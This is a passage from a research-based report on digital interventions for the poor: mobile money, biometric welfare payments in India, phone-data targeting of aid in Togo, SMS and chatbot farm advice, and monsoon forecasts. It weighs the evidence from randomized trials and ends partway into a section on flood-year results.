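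The review is less reassuring about the extreme poor. Many of the 28 evaluations tested something added to mobile money, such as a savings account, a loan or a wage payment, among people who already had a job, a business or a microfinance group. Wieser and colleagues name only the Mozambican and Bangladeshi trials as closely related to their own in Uganda. The Ugandan trial is one of the few disappointing results in the review, along with one from Afghanistan, where violence deterred people from using mobile money. But the Ugandan trial is the only one of the three rural trials that sampled households regardless of whether they had a phone or a migrant member, so it is arguably the most relevant to a plan to reach the poorest rural Africans.

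Mobile money can also help in ways unrelated to remittances. Heath and Riley (2024), in *Digital Financial Services and Women's Empowerment*, studied 750 women in 152 Tanzanian microfinance groups and switched a random half of the groups from cash to mobile repayments. In the switched groups, women's control over their own money rose by 0.37 SD and their say in household decisions by 0.22 SD, with the largest gains among those who had started with the least say. Total household consumption stayed the same, but more of it went on children's clothes and schooling. Nearly all the women had used mobile money before, so the trial is about better use of the technology by people it had already reached.

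J-PAL cites a trial among vulnerable Kenyan women in which promoting mobile savings made the women more secure but reduced the informal help that people in the community gave each other. Those who relied most on that help may have ended up worse off.

### Overcharging by agents

An agent can overcharge a customer who does not know the official fee. This small-scale form of elite capture reduces the gain from each transfer, and people who rarely use the service have few chances to learn the right price.

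In Ghana, the economist Francis Annan tested a cheap programme that gave customers information to protect them against misconduct. J-PAL reports that it reduced agent fraud by 72% and the severity of fraud by 86%. More people then used mobile money services, and agents' revenues rose because they handled more transactions. Honest pricing was apparently in the agents' own interest, but no single agent could easily prove his honesty to customers. VoxDev's *Mobile money* describes the result as benefiting everyone in the market.

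Practice also seems to help. When Bangladeshi factories paid wages into mobile accounts, workers learned to make transactions on their own and became less likely to pay illicit fees. General warnings work less well. In an online trial in Kenya, standard advice on avoiding fraud made people better at spotting scams but worse at recognising genuine messages, which suggests the advice mainly made them more suspicious.

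### Loans by phone

Suri and Jack's surveys did not resolve Bateman and colleagues' worry about debt, and later studies have found mixed results. A non-randomized study in Kenya found that people offered small short-term loans were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut back on any expense after a bad event, from a base of 68%, but it found no effect on their assets, wealth or overall consumption. In a randomized evaluation in Nigeria, automatic approval for a digital loan improved people's sense of well-being but had no measurable effect on income, spending or their ability to withstand shocks. Such a loan can give a family money when it needs it, but the family still has to repay it with interest.

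Many borrowers do not repay digital loans on time. In Malawi, 62% paid late, paid only part or never paid, and lenders charged higher late fees than they advertised. Borrowers had used the loans mainly for airtime, food, and business or farming. VoxDev reports that fast digital credit in Mexico may have made borrowers more likely to take on too much debt and to default. Some lenders also sell goods on credit and switch them off remotely after a missed payment, so a family can lose the use of something it has partly paid for. J-PAL cautions that borrowers may still be at risk even where studies have found no harm from digital loans.

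## Welfare payments by biometric card in India and by phone in Togo

Mobile money mostly helped families who had a relative to send them money. A government can also pay families without one, but the officials who handle the payments often keep some of the money. Two Indian states tried to stop this theft by checking recipients' fingerprints. Togo, which had no list of its poor when the COVID-19 pandemic began, used satellite images and phone records to decide whom to pay. The Indian reforms provide unusually direct evidence on elite capture, because researchers can compare the payments in official records with what households say they received.

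### How officials took wages in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment guarantee, NREGS, offers every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. It has no income test, on the assumption that better-off people won't want to do manual labour. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, an official called a field assistant recorded who had worked, and the wages went to post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, gave the field assistant their passbooks and let him withdraw the cash.

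*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) gives an example of how the theft worked. A worker earns 100 rupees. The field assistant reports 150 and hands over 90, so he keeps 50 by over-reporting and 10 by underpaying. He can also claim wages for people who do not exist ("ghosts") or for real people who did no work and received nothing ("quasi-ghosts").

The state's reform, called Smartcards, changed both who paid out the money and how recipients proved their identity. Banks and their contractors hired local women to pay out cash in the villages. Recipients gave their fingerprints and received a card with a chip. To collect a payment, they put the card in a device and scanned one of their ten fingers, which the device chose at random. The device compared the print with the card and printed a receipt. The state also used this system to pay pensions, usually 200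 rupees (about $3) a month, to poor people who were elderly, widowed or disabled. People without a card could still collect their money from the same woman, who recorded the payment on paper.

The researchers and the state government randomly chose which subdistricts would get the cards first. They compared 112 early subdistricts with 45 late ones, in eight districts with about 19 million rural residents, and surveyed 8,114 households two years after the rollout began. The government ran the reform itself, so the results are a better guide to what other governments could achieve than results from a small charity-run pilot would be.

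### What the Smartcards changed

By the end of the trial, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts went to people with cards, so the intention-to-treat effects below are those of a reform that was only partly carried out.

| | Late subdistricts | Effect of Smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| NREGS leakage | 30.7% | −12.7 percentage points |
| Household NREGS earnings per week | 146 rupees | +35 rupees (24%) |
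| Households that did NREGS work | 42% | +7.1 percentage points |
| Wait for wages after the work | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days shorter |
| Time spent collecting a payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes shorter |
| Pension leakage | about 6% | −2.8 percentage points |

The government spent no more in the early subdistricts than in the late ones, so the extra earnings apparently came from money that officials had been taking. The fall in NREGS leakage from 30.7% to 18% is less certain than the rise in earnings. Households had 1.9 job cards on average, but the official payments in the sample covered only one of them, so the researchers had to scale up the official figures. This widened the margin of error, and the fall has a p-value of 0.11.

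Most of the gain went to families who had previously received nothing, while households that were already being paid saw no significant change. In the late subdistricts, 26% of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported no income from the scheme. Smartcards cut this share by 8.4 percentage points. Officials could no longer collect wages in the name of someone who held a Smartcard, and they seem to have responded by giving Smartcard holders real work. Part of the 24% rise in earnings is therefore pay for extra work, and a family that gave up another job to do it had a smaller net gain than the 24% rise.

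The new payment system and the fingerprint checks seem to have had different effects. Payments sped up for everyone in the villages that switched, with or without a card, probably because local women were paying out the cash nearby. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint checks reduced it. This evidence is weaker than the main results because cards were not assigned by lottery within villages. Together, the changes cost about $4 million for NREGS, compared with an estimated $38.5 million a year in reduced leakage.

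### Whether poorer recipients lost out

Smartcards could have harmed people who had trouble enrolling or whose fingerprints the device could not read. To check, the researchers ranked households in each group of subdistricts by how much they received and how long they waited, and compared households at the same rank. The early subdistricts did no worse at any rank. The gains also did not depend on how well a village had been doing beforehand, and people were as likely to receive a pension as before. Among recipients who had used or enrolled for a card, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system.

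These results make widespread harm unlikely, but they cannot rule out losses for some people. If one widow lost her wages and another equally poor woman gained the same amount, the comparison by rank would show no change. In the villages that switched, workers without cards earned 55 rupees a week less than workers in the late subdistricts. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that people who worked less were also less likely to enrol, which would explain the difference even if nobody had lost money, but the data are not enough to tell whether this is the reason. Pensioners were also more likely than workers to call enrolment difficult (29% compared with 19%).

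### Fingerprint checks on food rations in Jharkhand

The same economists found a much worse outcome in the state of Jharkhand, which made people prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID, to collect subsidised food. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) study the reforms using randomized and natural experiments. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point, or about one in twenty of the 33 million people living in the state at the 2011 census.

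The fingerprint checks seem to have done little to reduce theft. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply to the economists by researchers who had studied the same reform, calls the reform "pain without gain". They argue that the checks had little effect on leakage, partly because identity fraud was never a serious problem, and that the randomized trial's results match their own findings. Shopkeepers usually stole by handing over less than they recorded, for example by giving 20 kg of rice to a family owed 25 kg and recording 25. A fingerprint shows that the customer came to the shop, but not how much rice she took home. The fall in corruption that Muralidharan and colleagues report therefore probably came from other parts of the reforms.

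Families could also lose their rations without failing a fingerprint check. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that in March 2017 Jharkhand's most senior civil servant said the state would cancel every ration card not linked to an Aadhaar number. Such a rule removes fake households, but also real ones that have not completed the paperwork. The state's food minister confirmed that one family in which someone had died had lost its card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

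The two states got different results partly because they had different kinds of theft. In Andhra Pradesh, officials mostly claimed money in the names of people who were not there, which a fingerprint check can prevent. In Jharkhand, dealers often cheated customers who came in person, which a fingerprint check does not stop. Andhra Pradesh also stopped distributing cash through the people who had been stealing it, whereas Jharkhand still distributed rations through the same kind of dealer. Andhra Pradesh also continued to pay people who had no card.

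### What it costs to keep paying people without cards

About 11% of the households on the NREGS lists in Andhra Pradesh did not exist, and Smartcards did not significantly reduce that share. Because the state still paid people without cards, officials could keep collecting payments in the names of these households. Refusing to pay anyone without a card would have stopped this, but it would also have cut off real workers who had not enrolled.

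Suppose a state pays $10 a month to each of 1,000 names, 110 of which belong to no real family. It then stops paying anyone without a card, which cuts off all 110 false names and 90 real families. Spending falls by $2,000 a month. A minister could report all of this as theft prevented, although $900 of it used to go to poor families. The reform has reduced what the poor receive unless the state finds those families and pays them. The $1,100 saved from theft would help the poor only if the state spent it on them.

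In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, spending stayed the same and recipients got more of it. Only a household survey can distinguish these cases. $10 matters far more to a destitute family than to the official who steals it, so there is a good case for tolerating some payments to fake beneficiaries until the real families without cards have enrolled.

### How Togo chose recipients from satellite images and phone records

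In 2020, more than half of the roughly 8 million people in Togo, in West Africa, lived below the international poverty line. That April, the government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. It first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, identifying them by their occupations in the voter register. Reaching the rural poor was harder, because Togo had no registry of household incomes and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues developed a method for finding them when the government extended the programme with the charity GiveDirectly, and describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

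1. A model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries used satellite images to estimate the wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each of the 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units. The government chose the poorest 100.
2. In September 2020, interviewers phoned mobile subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews. They asked about possessions and family members, and the researchers used a formula to turn the answers into an estimate of daily consumption.
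3. The researchers matched these estimates to the subscribers' phone records, which show when, where and with whom people communicate but not what they say. From about 1,000 measures, such as how many contacts people have and how often they call at night, a machine-learning model learned which patterns go with poverty.
4. The model then estimated the consumption of the other subscribers in the area. The programme could afford to pay the poorest 29%, which put the cut-off at about $1.25 a day.
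5. People applied by dialling a free number from any basic phone and entering their voter ID. Those who qualified received mobile money, and the system opened an account for anyone who did not have one.

Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months. The rural programme eventually paid 138,589 people. Sending the money by phone also reduced delivery costs. J-PAL reports that in an earlier programme in Niger, mobile payments cost 20% less per transfer than handing out cash and halved the distance recipients had to travel.

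### How many of the poorest the model missed

Aiken and colleagues compared methods for both the actual rural programme and a hypothetical national one by their exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that each would leave out.

| Method of choosing 29% of people | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
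| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Ideal registry of every household | no data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the model found 47 of every 100 of the poorest subscribers, while the two geographic methods would have found 39 and 33. In a national programme, the model would have found only 2 to 5 more in every 100 than the geographic methods, and paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than using the model.

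An ideal registry would have missed 37% of the poorest in the national programme, compared with 50% for the phone model. The 37% is optimistic, because the researchers built and tested the registry's formula on the same survey, and a real registry becomes less accurate as families' circumstances change. The phone model also goes out of date. When the researchers used a model and phone records about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were among the poorest fell by 10–14%, which erased most of its advantage over targeting by geography. A government can therefore use the phone model quickly in an emergency, but has to keep paying for new surveys to go on using it.

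The rural figures also depend on a rough measure of poverty. Interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone, so "the poorest" here are the people ranked lowest by a formula that estimates it. The formula explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built only for rural areas explained 17%.

### People without a SIM card

People without a SIM card and the use of a phone could not receive Novissi, however poor they were. In 2018–2019, half of rural adults owned a phone (71% of men and 33% of women). Households that gave survey interviewers no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. The exclusion errors in the table do not count people without an active phone. If aid workers had handed out cash in person, a geographic method could also have reached people without phones, and its disadvantage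 might have shrunk or disappeared.

Families could register several SIM cards on one shared phone, which helped people without their own handset. But the model could score only SIM cards that had been used to make a call or send a text between March and September 2020, and 27% of registered cards had not been. Many people had probably bought a card in order to apply, and they could not qualify because the model had no phone records to assess.

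Others missed out because they did not register, so the model never assessed them. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four tries. By the end of January 2021, 49,083 people had qualified. The 100 cantons had about 529,000 voters, so the poorest 29% would be about 153,000 people. Even if everyone who qualified belonged to that group, the programme had reached less than a third of it. If about half did, as the model's accuracy suggests, it had reached about one in six.

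Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly reject poor women than poor men. That is reassuring about the algorithm, but it is weak evidence that the programme as a whole treated women fairly, because two-thirds of rural women had no phone. The digital system gave officials little opportunity to add their relatives to the list or keep part of the cash, but it still left out most of the poorest people.

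### What the transfers did for those who got them

The programme could not pay everyone at once, so a lottery among eligible people decided who would be paid first. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) compares two groups. The first, of 27,673 people, received five monthly payments from the time they registered. The second, of 21,410 people, received the same total from June 2021 and did not know beforehand that the money was coming. Interviewers phoned people from both groups in May 2021, before the second group was paid.

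The payments raised food security by 0.06 SD, mental health by 0.07 SD and people's view of their own economic position by 0.04 SD. Effects on the other outcomes, such as access to health care, were positive but not statistically significant. Across all outcomes together, the gain was 0.06 SD, enough to move the middle recipient from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The payments were also small, with women receiving about $38 a month, adjusted for purchasing power, or 25 cents a day for each member of a family of five.

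Only 39% of the people interviewers tried to reach gave usable answers, but the rate was similar in both groups, so the comparison is probably fair. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* reports that food security and mental health improved more in the northern region of Savanes, which also received a separate government payment, though the researchers could not establish why. Women received larger payments than men but did not gain detectably more. The trial measured the cash's effects only on people the model had already selected, so it does not show whether the same money would have done more good if the government had chosen recipients in another way.

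The researchers also tested whether phone records could replace the survey in measuring the programme's effects. The model could distinguish poorer from richer subscribers, but it could not reliably detect the improvement in food security. This is a serious limitation for emergency aid, since the people going hungry this month may not be those who were poorest last year.

### Machine-learning targeting since Togo

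Later work has found the same strengths and weaknesses elsewhere. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For household possessions, the correlation ranged from 0.20 in one rural Afghan province to 0.59 across Togo. For food security, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.17, which is close to useless for deciding who needs food. A survey of about 1,000 people was enough to train a reasonably accurate model.

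Much of the accuracy came from distinguishing city dwellers from villagers. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation was 0.44–0.60 for the whole country but only 0.32–0.37 among rural people. Phone records could still be the best option in a poor rural area, as in Novissi, because knowing where people live helps even less when all their neighbours are poor too. But they rank individuals there only roughly, so a family just above the cut-off may easily be poorer than one just below it.

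*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that more flexible machine-learning methods often improve targeting only modestly, and that the gains vary between places. The paper focuses instead on how governments use the predictions. The simplest approach is to pay each family as if its predicted income were its true income. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions about the prediction errors, another rule does at least as well whatever families' true incomes are, and sometimes better. A government could therefore improve its targeting without collecting new data.

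None of this helps families missing from the data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this warning when it describes a study in Afghanistan that used phone records to look for households eligible for an "ultra-poor" programme. People without phones may be the most marginalised of all, and a model trained on phone records cannot find them. Someone has to visit their villages and register them in person, which Togo did not have time to do in 2020.

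## Text-message advice to farmers in Kenya and Rwanda

Most of the extreme poor live in the countryside, and many of them farm. Governments have long sent officers to advise farmers on seed, soil and pests, a service called agricultural extension, but they have too few officers. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, reports that Kenya has about one public officer per 5,000 farmers, and that government officers are 22 times more likely to reach large-scale farmers than those with less than a hectare. A text message costs a cent or less and works on the cheapest phone. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, tested whether farmers act on advice sent by text, using six randomized trials with about 128,000 maize farmers.

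### Six trials of messages about lime

All six programmes, which ran between 2015 and 2019, recommended agricultural lime, a cheap material that reduces soil acidity so that maize can take up nutrients. Only 32% of farmers who got no messages could name lime as a remedy for acidity. Four of the programmes also recommended particular chemical fertilizers.

The messages came from KALRO, Kenya's public agricultural research agency; One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells seed and fertilizer on credit; and a partnership of two nonprofits, Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) and Precision Development (PxD). Farmers received between one and 28 texts in a season.

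Farmers may tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear, so the researchers tracked purchases instead. One Acre Fund had its own order records. In the other three trials, farmers in both groups got discount coupons for local shops, and the shopkeepers recorded who used them.

| Trial | Farmers | Where the farmers came from | Odds ratio for following the lime advice (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
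| KALRO, Kenya | 773 | Door-to-door visits | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, first trial | 1,897 | Lists from earlier farm programmes | 1.15 (0.86–1.54) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, second trial | 5,890 | Customers of farm-supply shops | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, first trial | 4,884 | Its own clients | 1.38 (1.14–1.67) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, second trial | 32,572 | Its own clients | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) |
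| One Acre Fund, Rwanda | 82,873 | Its own clients | 1.17 (1.04–1.32) |

Across all the recommendations, the combined odds ratio for following the advice was 1.22, with a range of 1.16 to 1.29. If 10% of farmers would have followed the advice anyway, an odds ratio of 1.22 means 11.9% would with the messages. The researchers' direct estimate is also a rise of 2 percentage points, or about two more farmers following the advice for every 100 who got messages. Purchases of other inputs did not fall.

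The same odds ratio amounts to a smaller percentage-point increase where few people buy the product to begin with. In Rwanda, 4% of farmers who received no messages ordered lime, so an odds ratio of 1.17 implies an increase to only about 4.6%.

### Why small trials find nothing

The two smallest trials in the table found no clear effect on lime purchases, while the four larger ones did. But the ranges overlap, and Fabregas and colleagues found no statistical sign that the true odds ratios differed. The different results therefore don't show that the messages worked in some trials and failed in others, or that KALRO did something wrong.

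In a trial of KALRO's size, where about 10% of farmers buy the product, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points either way, twice the effect the researchers were looking for. A trial would need about 3,800 farmers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. KALRO's coupons also recorded purchases in the following season, when the effect may have faded.

Earlier studies had similarly mixed results. In Kenya, texts to sugar cane farmers raised yields in one trial but had no significant effect in a second. In India, Fafchamps and Minten found no effect from a text service that sent weather, prices and farming advice. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that chance and small samples may explain much of the variation. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the Indian service worked. Six trials are also too few to establish that all such programmes work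 equally well, and the effects of these six did differ when measured in percentage points.

### Repetition, detail and phone calls

One Acre Fund randomly varied how many times it repeated each message and how it worded the message. On average, each extra text raised the share of farmers buying lime by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and nearly all of this came from the second message. Messages that stressed higher yields or compared the farmer with others did about as well as plain ones. Writing "your family" instead of "you" made the lime messages slightly less effective.

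In two trials, some farmers received extra information about soil acidity in their area and how much lime to use. In one trial, they learned more about lime than farmers who got general messages, but they were not significantly more likely to buy it in either trial. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) likewise found that personalised advice in India and Kenya did no better than generic advice.

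In another trial, field officers phoned some of the farmers to go over the messages. The calls made more farmers aware of lime but did not raise purchases. Only 13% of farmers offered a call asked for one, and less than 1% used One Acre Fund's free hotline.

A season after the messages stopped, the odds ratios had fallen to 1.06 for lime and 1.08 for fertilizer, and neither was clearly different from no effect. Among farmers who got messages again in the second season, the odds ratio for lime was 1.29. Farmers who already knew about lime responded as much as those who didn't. The texts therefore seem to work partly as reminders, and a service would have to send them every season.

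### What farmers reported and what they bought

Four trials have both survey answers and purchase records for lime. The odds ratios from the surveys were about 19% higher than those from the purchase records. In one trial, the researchers checked the answers of farmers who reported using lime but had not redeemed a coupon. Of those who named a shop, 17% named one that had not stocked lime in that period, compared with 9% of other farmers.

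Some farmers probably said they had bought lime only to be polite. Others may really have bought it elsewhere, for instance from One Acre Fund, and the coupons would not record those purchases. Fabregas and colleagues think the true effect lies between the survey and coupon estimates, and they rely on the lower one. For fertilizer, the surveys did not exaggerate the effect.

### How the benefits come to 46 times the cost

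Fabregas and colleagues estimate that a very large programme could bring farmers $46 in profit for each dollar it spent on messages. They did not measure harvests or profits. Instead, they combined the extra purchases with yields from other agronomic studies:

1. The messages led the average farmer to buy 1.18 kg more lime. In the median of four field trials in the region, 10 kg of lime produced 10.3 kg more maize, for a profit of about $2.10. The average gain from lime is therefore about 25 cents.
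2. The extra fertilizer adds about 7 cents, for a total of 32 cents per farmer per season.
3. Seven messages at a tenth of a cent each cost 0.7 cents, and 32 divided by 0.7 is about 46.

The ratio is high mainly because the messages cost almost nothing. It would fall to about 4.5 at the price the medium-sized programmes paid, about one cent per message. The gain is also uncertain, because the margin of error means the effect on lime purchases could be between 0.1 and 2.3 kg, worth 2 to 48 cents. At one cent per message, a gain of 2 cents would not cover the three lime messages.

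The estimate also leaves out the fixed costs of running a service. A programme that spent $300,000 a year on staff and soil data would need to reach nearly a million farmers in a season to break even. Governments and phone companies can reach that many, but most charities can't.

Even if the estimate is right, an average gain of 32 cents a season will not lift anyone out of poverty. A few farmers gain more than that. If the whole gain from lime went to the two extra farmers in every hundred who followed the advice, each would earn about $12 more. Texts could be an excellent use of a small budget and still make little difference to the average poor family.

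Several of the researchers had ties to the organizations they studied. Michael Kremer sits on PxD's board, and PxD paid for part of the research and for Giulia Zane's fellowship. Matthew Lowes worked for One Acre Fund, and Robert On volunteered there. The purchase results are unlikely to be very biased because they come from sales records. The benefit-cost ratio depends more on judgement, so an independent estimate would be more valuable there.

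### Harvests in India

Researchers in India have measured the effect on harvests, and the first results were less encouraging. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, studied a service that gave cotton farmers spoken advice by phone. The two-year trial covered 1,200 farmers in 40 villages in Gujarat, according to J-PAL. Farmers trusted the service and bought inputs it recommended. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that it increased the use of recommended seed by 0.09 SD, not far above the 0.06 SD average effect of their own text messages.

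But Cole and Fernando found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits. An earlier draft, Cole and Fernando (2016), reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin and by 8.6% for cotton among farmers who received reminders, and that each dollar spent returned $10. The early version of the Ugandan mobile money study was also much more favourable than the final one.

A second trial bears more directly on the 46:1 estimate for East Africa, which assumes that better use of inputs produces more maize. Cole, Harigaya and colleagues (2025), in *Using Satellites and Phones*, tested customised fertilizer advice by phone. Farmers managed fertilizer better, but the researchers detected no increase in yields. They may have missed a small gain, since rainfall and pests make yields vary a great deal from farm to farm.

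The best evidence of higher yields comes from the Indian state of Odisha, where the government and PxD run a free voice service for millions of farmers. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomized rollout of the service among 13,675 rice farmers. Harvests rose modestly on average, and farmers were much less likely to lose their crop. The benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop loss fell by up to 21%. Estimates from satellite images supported the survey results, though the researchers say the satellite method needs improvement. Two of the four researchers also work for PxD.

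Mobile money similarly helped families most after a shock. The Odisha service also sent timely advice about local pests and weather, while the East African texts mostly promoted two products.

### Which farmers received the texts

The main East African samples included only people with access to a phone. This requirement excluded few people in western Kenya, where 95% of the farmers KALRO visited met all the conditions for joining. It mattered more in Rwanda, where only about 48% of people had a mobile phone in 2017.

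Most participants were also used to buying farm supplies. One Acre Fund's clients order them on credit, and IPA and PxD recruited shop customers partly because these farmers were more likely to buy supplies. In the Kenyan samples, more than 80% of farmers had used fertilizer at planting, a higher share than studies have found elsewhere in the region. The researchers did not measure income or consumption, so we cannot tell how many participants were extremely poor.

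The effects of the messages did not differ significantly by sex, age, schooling or farm size. This is a more equal result than visiting officers have achieved, but most of the people studied could afford the recommended products, and a reminder to buy lime does not help a family that cannot afford it.

Messages may also have helped some farmers without phones. In Rwanda, One Acre Fund's clients belong to groups of about ten. Members without a registered phone were 0.3 percentage points more likely to order lime if others in their group received texts. This result is marginally significant, and the researchers could not repeat the test in Kenya, where almost everyone owns a phone.

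### Farmer chatbots

Text services send farmers advice chosen by the sender, whereas a chatbot lets a farmer ask about her own field. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such tools in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Software turns a farmer's spoken question into text and translates it. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, then looks up passages in a collection of farming documents, adds data such as local weather or market prices, and writes an answer. The software translates the answer back into the farmer's language and reads it aloud.

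The East African trials give some reason to doubt that AI advice would help farmers more than text messages do, since extra detail and conversation did not raise purchases. But the phone calls only repeated what was in the messages. The trials did not test whether it helps to answer a farmer's own question, such as what is wrong with a diseased leaf she has photographed.

FarmerChat, built by the nonprofit Digital Green, answers questions by text, voice or picture. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that over a million farmers use it, by Digital Green's own count. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 Kenyan users, 96% said the advice had improved their farming. The survey had no comparison group, and it relied on the kind of self-report that overstated lime use. 60 Decibels also compared the actions farmers reported with the app's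 recommendations, and 49% of the actions matched at least partly.

The users were not typical farmers. Half farmed less than an acre, but 51% had been to a university or polytechnic and only 28% were women. In the three text-message trials with data on schooling, between 53% and 71% of farmers had a primary education. Some users complained that they could not use the app without mobile data.

No randomized trial had reported FarmerChat's effect on harvests or incomes by early December 2026. Two are under way:

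| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 600 villages in Nakuru County | 317 villages in Oromia |
| Farmers | 3,000 | about 2,600 |
| How the app reaches them | Staff help farmers install it on their own phones | Extension officers learn to use it, and in some villages also sign up farmers |
| End date | March 2027 | January 2028 |

The Kenyan trial, registered in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025), will follow farmers over two seasons. Several of the trial's researchers work for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which also works with Digital Green to refine the app.

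Both trials may be too small to detect an effect as modest as that of text messages. According to the Ethiopian trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), titled *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, the smallest effect on fertilizer use that the trial could reliably detect is 0.17 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of the texts. Farm revenue would have to rise by about 21% for the trial to reliably detect the change. FarmerChat could therefore still be worth its cost even if the trial finds no effect.

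The Ethiopian design is more relevant to the poorest farmers because an officer can ask the app questions for farmers without smartphones. In Kenya, 50% of men and 42% of women have a smartphone, according to figures cited by 60 Decibels. In ISDM's *Ask, and they receive*, Digital Green staff say that owners of larger farms ask the app more questions, while small farmers more often go through extension workers. Mshale's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) describes a chatbot in Malawi called Ulangizi, which farmers reach through a local support agent who carries a smartphone.

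Even with an intermediary, a farmer may be unable to afford the treatment an app recommends. Pethe gives the example of a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and is correctly told it has fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys the crop, but cannot afford the recommended spray.

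## Monsoon forecasts for farmers in India

A farmer can act on a weather forecast without buying anything. If he learns a month ahead that the rains will be late, he can plant less land and borrow less for seed. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, produced partly by AI, to about 38 million farmers by text message. The best evidence that such forecasts help comes from a randomized trial three years earlier, but that trial used a different forecast and delivered it in person.

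### Why the date of the rains matters

In Telangana, the southern state where the trial took place, the monsoon brings about 80% of the year's rain. It arrives in early to mid-June on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. Planting just after the rains begin gives crops a longer season, but if a dry spell follows the first showers, the seeds may not germinate and the farmer loses what he spent on them, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

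*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) compared Indian harvests from 1997 to 2022. When the monsoon came three weeks late, rice yields fell by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%, even if total rainfall was the same. The arrival date therefore affects which crop is worth planting, as well as when to sow it.

Many farmers wait for the rain before they decide what to do that season. By then it can be too late to switch crops, prepare more land, or skip the season and look for work in the city, as Amir Jina told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. India's weather service has long predicted when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date is almost no help in predicting when rain will start elsewhere.

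### The Telangana trial

In May 2022, Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. They offered a forecast to farmers in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in 50, and nothing to farmers in the other 100. The sample had 1,240 households and left out heavily irrigated villages, where the date of the rains matters less.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the forecast using a statistical method, not AI. The method had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years. Interviewers explained the forecast to farmers face to face, with the backing of ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the region trust. More than 85% of those offered the forecast took it.

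Before any farmers heard the forecast, each one spread ten beans over a calendar to show when he expected the monsoon. Some expected it four weeks earlier than others. Two weeks later, farmers in the comparison villages were still wrong by about ten days on average, while those offered the forecast were about two and a half days closer to the true date.

The forecast correctly predicted an average year. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rains and good news for those who had expected late ones. The table compares each group with similar farmers in villages without the forecast. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

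| Effect of the forecast | Farmers who expected early rains | Farmers who expected average timing | Farmers who expected late rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3%* | +21% |
| Spending on seed, fertilizer, labour and other inputs | −9%* | −4%* | +31% |
| Chance of growing a cash crop | +1.5 percentage points* | +4.5 points* | +17 points |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119* | −$65* |
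| Farm profit, farmers without flood losses | −$341* | −$96* | +$498* |

Farmers clearly used the forecasts, since those who got good news expanded and those who got bad news cut back on land. Insurance, by contrast, led farmers who expected early or average rains to invest more but had no effect on more pessimistic farmers, who were wrongly holding back.

### Food and profits in a flood year

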